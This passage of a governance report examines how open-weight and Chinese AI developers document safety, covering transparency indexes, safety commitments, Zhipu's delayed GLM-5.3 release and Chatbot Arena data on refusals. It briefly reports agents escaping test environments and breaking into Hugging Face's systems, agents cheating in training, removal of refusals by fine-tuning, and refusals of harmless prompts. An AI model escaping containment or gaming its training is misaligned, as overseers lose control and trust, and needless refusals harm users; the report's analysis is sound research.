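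Few model cards have a section on environmental impact, but developers seem to have been willing to publish one when it took them no effort. Of the 639 such sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 appear to have come from software that trains a model and writes part of its card automatically.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. In November 2022 one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared each model's downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. They needed the comparison group because ChatGPT came out while they were tracking the second batch of models and could have raised interest in every model on the site. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately relative to that group.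 This gives developers a commercial reason to write a card, but not necessarily to discuss harm in it.

By 2026 nearly every popular open model had a model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January. They found cards for 498, safety-related content in 376, and an acceptable use policy for only 106. They relied on keyword searches, so the 376 include cards with little more than a general warning. A typical warning was that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of what the developer had tested or how.

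Users don't seem to have pushed developers towards fuller safety documentation. Among the 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a card contained. This is consistent with the 2022 result that the top cards were fuller, since that study compared them with thousands of hobbyists' cards. Among popular models, the developer mattered far more than downloads. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety terms, while Alibaba's Qwen cards contained few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but the cards don't mention it, so people who download the model may never learn that it exists.

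### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, looks beyond model cards to everything a company has made public about its flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. Of these, 34 covered the data, computing power and labour behind the model, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use.

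The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to answer the questions in a report. For six others, including Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the researchers searched for the answers themselves, with help from an AI agent. Two people separately scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into working with the researchers.

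A high score also doesn't mean a model is safe. On several questions, a company can earn the point by admitting that it does nothing, for example that it takes no steps in training to reduce risks. Zephyr's developers could have earned such points because they wrote that they had left safety out.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Among the companies most relevant here, the scores were:

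| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Google |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |

The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists a score for each of the two Chinese companies. The scores are consistent with the average of 29 that Wan and colleagues report for the pair.

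### Why the average fell

Much of the fall comes from the researchers scoring a different set of companies. Nine companies appear in both editions. Seven of them lost roughly 100 points in total, while IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained a combined 47. The average for the nine therefore fell by five or six points, compared with 17 overall. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image company Midjourney, averaged only 21.5. The five companies that dropped out, including Germany's Aleph Alpha, had averaged over 60.

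Of the 100 questions used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and 9 were unchanged. Wan and colleagues deliberately made many of them stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

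Nobody can say exactly how much of each fall the new questions explain, because the researchers did not apply them to the 2024 models. The new questions can't explain everything, since IBM and Writer did much better under the same rules. Some companies also withdrew information. OpenAI, for instance, named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

Mistral's fall of 37 points is especially hard to interpret. In 2024 the researchers scored Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and in 2025 they scored Mistral Medium 3, which Mistral kept closed. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't. But Anthropic didn't write one in 2025 either and lost only five points.

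Mistral documents the tools it offers customers but says almost nothing about the model underneath, which is consistent with its view that the deployer should decide what to block. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Medium 3 no points on any of the 34 questions about how Mistral built it, or on any of the five about risks. The report quotes Mistral's help page, which says, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." It notes Mistral's moderation service but gives no credit for it on the questions about safety training, because the service is separate from the model. Mistral earned four points out of five on safeguards for people who build on the model.

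Meta's case is clearer. It wrote its own report and published the weights of its flagship model in both years, so neither of those changes can account for its loss of 29 points. The stricter questions may explain some of it. But Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and nothing like the list of harmful behaviours it gave for Llama 2. In 2023 Meta had written the fullest account of safety work by any developer outside the frontier. It may have done as much safety work on Llama 4, but it published much less about it.

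DeepSeek and Alibaba got the same result on 88 of the 100 questions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may suit Western companies better and that English searches may miss Chinese documents, although a Chinese speaker on the team also searched. Chinese companies also file test questions and keyword lists with the authorities, but an index of public information doesn't count these filings. Two other Chinese developers are missing from the index because Zhipu didn't answer the researchers and Baidu declined to take part.

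Under the index, a company also earns the point for testing risks only if it publishes the results when it releases the model. DeepSeek's full safety report on R1 came eight months after the release, so it would not have qualified. Four of the 13 companies met this standard, while 12 published test results for their models' abilities. Good ability scores help to sell a model, and Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

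### Open weights and closed safety records

In 2025 the five companies whose flagship models anyone could download averaged 50 on the index, against 35 for the eight with closed flagships. That lead came mostly from high scores by IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30, though their open models are far better known.

Three groups of questions show the gap between the two kinds of openness most clearly. The first covers basic facts about the model, such as its size, architecture and parent models. The other two cover which risks the company considered and tested for, and what it did about them in training and in protecting the weights.

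| Company | Weights public? | Facts about the model (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Measures against risks (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | No | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | No | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | No | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how their models are built but a fair amount about risks. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba do the reverse. If competition with ChatGPT had spread the leading labs' safety reporting habits along with their training methods, these three companies should have scored better in the last two columns. Mistral received its single point for describing how it protects its weights from theft, a safeguard that mostly benefits the company itself.

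IBM shows that a company can publish both kinds of information, but it is an unusual case. It estimates that its Granite model cost about $10 million in total, so it had fewer expensive secrets to protect than a company at the frontier. It also sells to businesses, which carry some of the risk when they build on a model and so have reason to ask about it. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of those that also run consumer apps. Customer demand may well encourage documentation, though apparently more when the customers are businesses than when they are chatbot users.

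Casper and colleagues checked whether developers report the extra safeguards that open-weight models need. They took one widely used family of language models from each of the ten developers with the most downloads, and looked for five kinds of safeguard in the reports and model cards.

The developers of six of the ten models described choosing or filtering training data for safety. IBM devoted a section to this, while OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, and Google and Alibaba each wrote one to three sentences. The count of six is lenient because some of these passages are more about later safety training than the original data. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 contained nothing on the subject. None of the ten models came from a European developer.

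Developers almost never mentioned the other four safeguards. None mentioned training the model to resist later tampering, releasing it in stages, or using provenance tools such as watermarks, which help trace where copies go. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for its open-weight gpt-oss. In this test, the developer fine-tunes its own model for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous it becomes.

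Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have used these methods without reporting them, or that the methods may not be good enough yet. The second explanation is quite plausible for tamper resistance. By their account, the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them. Weak defences are less of an excuse for skipping the tests, because such an attack can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so any of these companies could afford at least a basic trial. The review also leaves out separate safety products, so it does not count Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifiers.

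### Cards for modified models

Many people who use an open-weight model use a version that someone else has altered. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) collected such versions of several models from Hugging Face, kept the model cards that contained words about fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model judge what each card documented.

| Original model | Modified versions found | Cards kept | Describe the task | Describe the training data | Document safety |
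|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 | 422 | 148 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 1,878 | 815 | 324 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 388 | 331 | 112 | 41 |

Of the 1,253 versions of the smallest Llama, only 60, or under 5%, had cards that counted as documenting safety. Even that figure overstates how many addressed safety, because a card could count if its author explained that they had removed the model's refusals. As in 2022, developers were much more willing to describe what they had built than how it might do harm.

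Copying Meta's original card would not solve the problem, because Meta's test results may no longer hold once somebody has fine-tuned the model. Chae and colleagues also note that the card for a distilled model rarely makes clear where the model's refusals and tone came from. Someone using a model three steps removed from the original may not know whose safety training it had or how much of it remains.

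One proposal is a separate safety card for each model that would list the earlier models it was built from, the sources of its safety training, and how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. The card would help if people filled it in, but hobbyists who upload fine-tuned models have no obvious reason to do so, and most have no means of testing for misuse. Hugging Face could require some of the information before it accepts an upload, or the training software could add the list of earlier models automatically, as it already does for environmental impact.

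### Is documentation just ceremony?

A sceptic could argue that model cards are mostly for show, because developers write them about their own products and choose what to include. Chae and colleagues take this objection seriously, and cite research on nutrition labels and privacy notices which found that compulsory disclosure often fails to inform anyone. They also discuss "safetywashing", where a company publishes impressive safety figures that have little to do with how safe its product is.

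They reply that the readers of a model card are mainly other developers, who can use technical information better than a shopper reading a label. That is probably true of a bank's engineers, but less so of the many hobbyists on Hugging Face. A stronger reply is that outsiders need documents to check what tests can't measure. Anyone with the weights can measure how often a model refuses, but testing won't reliably show which dangers the developer looked for before release or what it removed from the training data. Test scores are also hard to trust without such information, because a model may have seen the questions in training. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

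Much of what developers publish is uninformative. A warning that a model may produce harmful content can never turn out to be false, so readers learn nothing from it about that particular model. But IBM published scores for seven kinds of harm, from 0.81 out of 1 for leaking personal data to 0.87 for deception, along with the code and prompts behind its risk tests. A competitor could rerun the tests and publicly expose any wrong figures. No other company in the index made its risk tests repeatable.

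Some companies probably leave sections blank on their lawyers' advice, because publishing the results of tests for harm gives critics something to quote. A company that never tests has no results to disclose, so it faces less risk than a more careful company as long as customers and regulators accept blank sections.

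## Safety teams, commitments and release decisions

Outsiders rarely see a company decide whether to act on a danger it has found in its model, so the evidence comes from surveys, interviews and a few releases that companies delayed or altered.

### The AI Safety Index

The widest survey is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It covers nine developers: the three frontier labs, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, grouped into six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how to weight the indicators.

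The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a D is worth 1 and an F nothing. Anthropic came first, and is included here for comparison:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
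| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which covers how models score on safety tests and what harm a company's products have done. But they failed on risk assessment, which covers whether a company looked for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, before it released a model.

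The evidence sheets for that second area are nearly empty for four companies. The institute found nothing on biological, chemical and cyber risks for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Zhipu released the same version of GLM-5 that it had tested for safety, but gave no details of the tests. It also published GLM-5's score on a hacking benchmark, but as a measure of ability rather than as part of a risk assessment.

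This is roughly what one would expect from companies whose regulators set pass marks for content but not for weapons or loss of control. It doesn't explain Mistral's results, since Mistral has no such regulator and failed in both areas.

Meta's low grade on current harms is partly due to other products. The reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents with sexual companion chatbots, so the comparison with Zhipu and Alibaba is not purely one of language models. Meta's risk assessment had improved a good deal since Llama 4. In its safety report on Muse Spark, a 2026 model, Meta concluded that the model without safeguards reached the company's "high" risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta added safeguards and released the model once it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

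That is close to what the authority test requires, since a finding led to a change before release. But Meta both set the threshold and judged whether the model had met it. According to the reviewers, Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions.

### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own activities. They cover whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company might reasonably decline to do either.

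The grades are also judgments, based mostly on public documents, and the institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. A company that raised its safety frameworks grade from F to C by publishing a good document could gain up to a third of a point overall, as much as Mistral's entire score. Small differences, such as the 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba, therefore mean little. It is much harder to attribute to the method the gap between the frontier labs, which all scored above 2, and everyone else, including xAI, which failed with 0.65.

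The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving the reviewers an account of Chinese law and suggesting that these companies may make few voluntary promises because they deal with officials in other ways. The reviewers, who included Yi Zeng, the head of a safety institute in Beijing, were not very impressed. They described leaving the most severe risks to government guidance as "complete passivity". Their criticism has some merit, because China had no binding national rules on those risks for companies to follow.

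### What Zhipu told the institute

Zhipu was the only Chinese or European company to answer the survey. Much less is known about how Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral work internally because they did not respond.

Zhipu said its Safety Center had more than ten technical staff, who worked on preventing jailbreaks, building classifiers and controlling what its online service produces. This is all immediate product safety work. Zhipu had not commissioned any independent organization to test its most capable model for dangerous abilities before release, and it had not published a safety framework "yet". It had an internal plan for keeping human-level AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were uncertain.

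Zhipu's answers on emergencies were much stronger. It said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported an emergency drill, a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster and government contacts. It said it had a written rule to notify a regulator if testing showed a model was too dangerous to deploy. OpenAI said it had no such rule.

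If these answers are accurate, somebody at Zhipu can act on a safety finding, at least in the company's own service. Zhipu can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The institute had no way to check the answers and says it has to assume that companies tell the truth.

The survey asked whether companies had run tampering tests, in which a company fine-tunes its own models to excel at dangerous tasks. Zhipu said it had run them in one area, deception and autonomy. It did not list hacking, which became the main worry about its next major release.

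According to the index, Alibaba divides the work between a safety team for the Qwen models and the company-wide security team. The reviewers raised Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades slightly because both had dedicated teams. Having a team is fairly weak evidence, though, since the team could be any size and might have no say over releases.

A department's name can be an even weaker guide to how much safety work it does. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models, has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, but its reported tasks are finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards for it and checking its quality. The department grew out of a data team set up in 2023. TechNode reports that it ranks alongside Seed, the company's model-building division, and that its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming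 at TikTok.

The reported tasks don't include red-teaming or deciding whether a model is ready for release, though good data can make a model safer and Wang's background suggests some experience with harmful content. The new rank may give the department more influence within ByteDance, or it may mainly reflect how valuable training data has become.

### Promises made in Seoul and in China

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu, Mistral and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out which severe risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits.

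This was an explicit promise to give safety findings authority. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its framework, and Zhipu and Mistral did not keep that part of the promise. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either company. Other companies outside the frontier did publish one, including Meta, the South Korean company Naver and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, so a moderately sized company could do it.

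Mistral has since made a similar promise by signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The code requires each company to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office but not to publish it in full, so Mistral may have rules that outsiders haven't seen. The reviewers were sceptical, partly because they found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down severe risks from AI.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul, but both joined a Chinese set of commitments in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body, collected signatures from 17 companies, including Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and study frontier risks. They did not promise to define intolerable risks or to hold back a model that posed them.

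These promises are easier to keep than the Seoul ones and harder to check. Zhipu has a safety team and tests its models, so it has apparently kept its domestic promises but missed the Seoul deadline. In the index, companies without a framework received a little credit for signing commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

The frontier labs had weakened their own promises by 2026, so a company that copied them then would have adopted a weaker rule than it would have in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's leaders could also overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could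 stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Governments asked for the Seoul commitments, an industry alliance organized the Chinese ones, and the EU wrote its code of practice to support a law. Customers had little to do with these efforts, and few people choose a chatbot based on the company's safety framework. That may help explain why frameworks spread much less than preference training, which made the product better.

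### An account from Shanghai

Interviews can reveal priorities that companies leave out of their documents. Several contributors to an Asia Society newsletter attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and described what they heard in a joint report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). They disagree somewhat about how much progress China has made, mainly because they looked at different organizations.

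Alvin Wang Graylin reports that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers did what the government required and already found it burdensome. People close to the regulators said "safety" meant security and control of information. They paid fairly little attention to misuse for weapons, and the labs paid almost none to the possibility of losing control of AI.

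The report doesn't name Graylin's contacts or their companies, or give the number of contacts. They may also have spoken differently about their work to an American visitor than they would to colleagues. Still, the account fits Zhipu's survey answers and the empty risk sheets for DeepSeek and Alibaba.

It is harder to reconcile with some of the companies' technical work. DeepSeek and Xiaomi had put substantial effort into stopping agents from cheating in training, although no regulator required this. They may not have thought of it as safety work, since cheating agents make a worse product. A lab can do a fair amount of alignment work while treating "safety" as the compliance department's job.

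### Institutes that cannot stop a release

Paul Triolo, who had also attended the previous year's conference, found that Chinese thinking on safety had advanced considerably. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, has usually referred to public safety and social stability. In Shanghai, Triolo heard much more about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and in the opening speech Xi Jinping spoke about keeping AI safe.

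Most of the organizations that impressed Triolo were institutes, not companies. China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies. Researchers at Tsinghua University work on international standards for testing, and Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic risks and agents that act on their own.

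Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable of these bodies. It trains large models itself, so its staff know how safety training changes a model and how test questions can leak into training data. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests on open and closed models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan in Shanghai for testing models and agents throughout their development.

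In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI also released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two kinds of limit. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If a model crosses a "red line", which marks an intolerable risk, its developer should suspend development or deployment. A year later, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published anything comparable.

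The laboratory's experts know how to test for severe dangers, but they can only advise and have no power over those companies. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect official approval. It would also have a conflict of interest in judging other companies' models, because it develops competing ones. Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, but they mostly check its content rather than test for these dangers.

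This makes Graylin's and Triolo's accounts easier to combine. China can have a growing community of safety researchers while its companies still treat safety as paperwork. The institutes may in time influence the companies through standards or by training their future employees, but the Shanghai framework is not evidence of what happens inside Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that during the wait only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments, while Zhipu tested and strengthened its safeguards.

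A governance researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed Zhipu was the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model over similar concerns earlier that year, so within months Zhipu had adopted a frontier lab's approach to releasing a dangerous model.

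The danger justified some caution. On a benchmark of 869 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours, compared with 29 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), calls this ability "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". The description is slightly odd, because Axios reports that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

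Zhipu also had reason to doubt its existing safeguards. It had released GLM-5.2 as open weights in June, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had assessed the model in July. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards were mixed and that it would still help an agent develop working attacks.

Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor what the model does. It published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the company had used the time for an additional safety evaluation.

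Zhipu delayed a release because of a safety concern, and most developers outside the frontier have no comparable example. But it set the length of the delay before it had the results of the safety evaluation. Nobody outside the company knows whether a bad result would have extended the delay, and the model card includes many benchmark scores but no findings from the evaluation. Meta's decision to hold back one size of Llama 2 in 2023 was in one respect stronger evidence that safety teams had authority over releases, because Meta said the safety work was unfinished and did not promise a release date.

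The delay may have had other benefits. Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical, and two weeks gives defenders some time to repair software. The delay also gave Zhipu a good deal of publicity, since saying a model is too dangerous to publish straight away implies that it is very good.

Most of the new protection was lost when Zhipu published the model, because the screening and monitoring run outside the model and users can fine-tune away its refusals. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after release. Hugging Face's page for the model later showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

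According to IT之家, the licence also requires organizations with an annual turnover above $10 billion to pass a security review if they want to offer the model to others as a service. This might make a large cloud company more careful. It probably wouldn't stop criminal hackers, who are unlikely to have that much turnover or to apply for a review even if they did.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably make cyber threats grow significantly faster, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company deeplearning.ai. OpenAI competes with Zhipu, and OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier.

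That incident gave Zhipu a good argument for openness. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because the guardrails that keep American models from discussing attacks also kept them from helping the victim of one.

Some evidence suggests that the alarm about open models was premature. American and British government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in July, and it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models did so in about 20 tasks on average with their safeguards switched off. But GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Zhipu's tests, so Kimi K3's result offers only limited reassurance about the newer GLM-5.3.

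### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish. The company said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from the training text and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning. It kept the general programming data, because programming is one of the main reasons people pay for these models. In Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

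The reduction is modest, and the new model is still better at attacks than the previous Kimi. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing open weights that were more capable in this field than any existing model. Under that standard, it could release a quite dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already available.

Still, unlike Zhipu's screening, this safeguard stays with the weights when they are downloaded. Casper and colleagues consider this kind of safeguard the most promising for open-weight models. GLM-5.3 gives some reason to doubt that it would last. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains in hacking came from later training. A well-funded group could presumably train Kimi the same way, though that would take far more work than removing refusals.

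Moonshot also gave up something of commercial value. Companies use models' hacking skills to test their own software, and Zhipu had advertised GLM-5.3's scores on hacking benchmarks. A firm that cared only about sales would probably not have worked to lower its model's scores.

The state may have influenced the decision. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, InternetUA reports, citing Reuters. It isn't clear whether publishing weights would count as an export under these rules, but a company that releases them worldwide would have reason to be careful.

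Moonshot must have planned the filtering well before the proposal came out, because it had to be in place during training. But the company could have expected some kind of restriction. Graylin and colleagues note that by July the press was reporting official meetings with large technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's best models. Lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their weights. They either had not heard about the plans or did not want to discuss them.

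The decisions on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also have little to do with ChatGPT's example. Both concern agents that can break into computers, and both followed a year in which American models had found thousands of unknown flaws and escaped from test environments. Developers would have learned little about either problem from a chatbot's refusals.

### Too few chips and too few people

Responding to the charge that they test too little, several Chinese developers told Graylin that American limits on chip exports leave them short of computing power, and that a lab with scarce resources is more likely to cut corners. They argued that the United States would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety. Engineers also spend a lot of time adapting models to Huawei's processors, which practitioners estimate are about two generations behind the best international ones.

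Some of this is convincing. Testing an agent takes much more computing than asking a chatbot a few hundred questions. In Zhipu's longer runs of the 869 exploit tasks, the model could work on each for up to six hours, so testing a single model could take more than 5,000 hours. A safety team of little more than ten people would also struggle to run an online service's defences while investigating biological weapons, hacking and deception.

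But Zhipu did run those tests, on its own model and two competitors' models, and put the scores in a table for customers. It had the computing power when the results would help sell the model. The same runs could have supported a public risk assessment at little extra cost.

Closing other gaps takes hardly any computing power. A company can write down who may stop a release, protect employees who report problems, publish the results it already has, or let an outside organization do some of the testing. Zhipu commissioned no outside testing. It might reasonably hesitate to give an American or British institute early access, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills and equipment to test its models.

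The chip argument is also convenient for the people making it, because they want chips for training too. Better supply would remove one obstacle to safety testing, but as long as the labs see safety mainly as compliance, they would probably use most of the extra computing power for the next model.

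## What users chose

ChatGPT's success showed that a huge number of people wanted a chat assistant. It showed little about what they thought of ChatGPT's refusals, because anyone who wanted the answers got the refusals as well. Researchers have since looked for places where people can choose between assistants with and without refusals.

### A vote between two answers

The best known of these is Chatbot Arena, a free website that the research organization LMSYS launched in spring 2023. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million votes.

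The Arena turns the votes into one score, *R*, for each model, on the scale that chess players use:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

An Arena model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. The ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula from reward modelling on a different scale, so the Arena is rather like the middle stage of RLHF, with the public replacing the contractors. But Anthropic and Meta told their contractors to judge harm separately from helpfulness, while Arena visitors can vote by any criteria they like.

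LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) put Vicuna at the top of its first ranking of openly available models, with 1,169 points. Users evidently liked this low-cost imitation of ChatGPT, much as crowd workers liked similar imitations whose errors they overlooked.

### What a refusal costs in votes

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used a trained classifier to sort the answers in nearly 50,000 Arena votes. The categories include ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morals; technical refusals, which cite a limit such as having no live data; and disclaimers, which mention the same concerns but then attempt the task.

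| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

A single refusal sharply lowers a model's chance of winning a comparison, but the effect on its rank depends on how often it refuses. Holding the models and answer length constant, Pasch links an ethical refusal to a 37-percentage-point lower chance of winning and a 32-point higher chance of losing. If a tie counts as half a win, each refusal lowers the model's expected score by about 35 percentage points. A model that refused 10% of prompts would then score 46.5% against an otherwise equal rival that never refused, a deficit of about 24 points on the Arena's scale. At the average refusal rate of 2.7%, the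 deficit is only about 6 points. That might matter between close competitors, but a developer would usually gain more from a better model.

Voters were probably right to reject many of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and some of those unflagged prompts asked for light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. They won 15% of the time when the prompt concerned illegal activity. Even refusals of plainly bad requests seldom won. Only the person who made the request votes, not the people the answer might harm, such as the target of a scam message.

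The Arena has also offered a ranking that excludes refusals. In the main ranking, a model that writes excellent answers but often refuses can fall behind a weaker one that always tries to answer. Excluding refusals corrects for this by comparing models only on the answers they wrote. It still gives no credit for refusing the right things, and neither ranking penalizes a model for readily explaining how to deploy ransomware.

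In another correction, LMSYS (2024) adjusted the scores for style, measured by the length of answers and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tied for first place and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose to third, so style had been affecting the rankings.

### Training for votes

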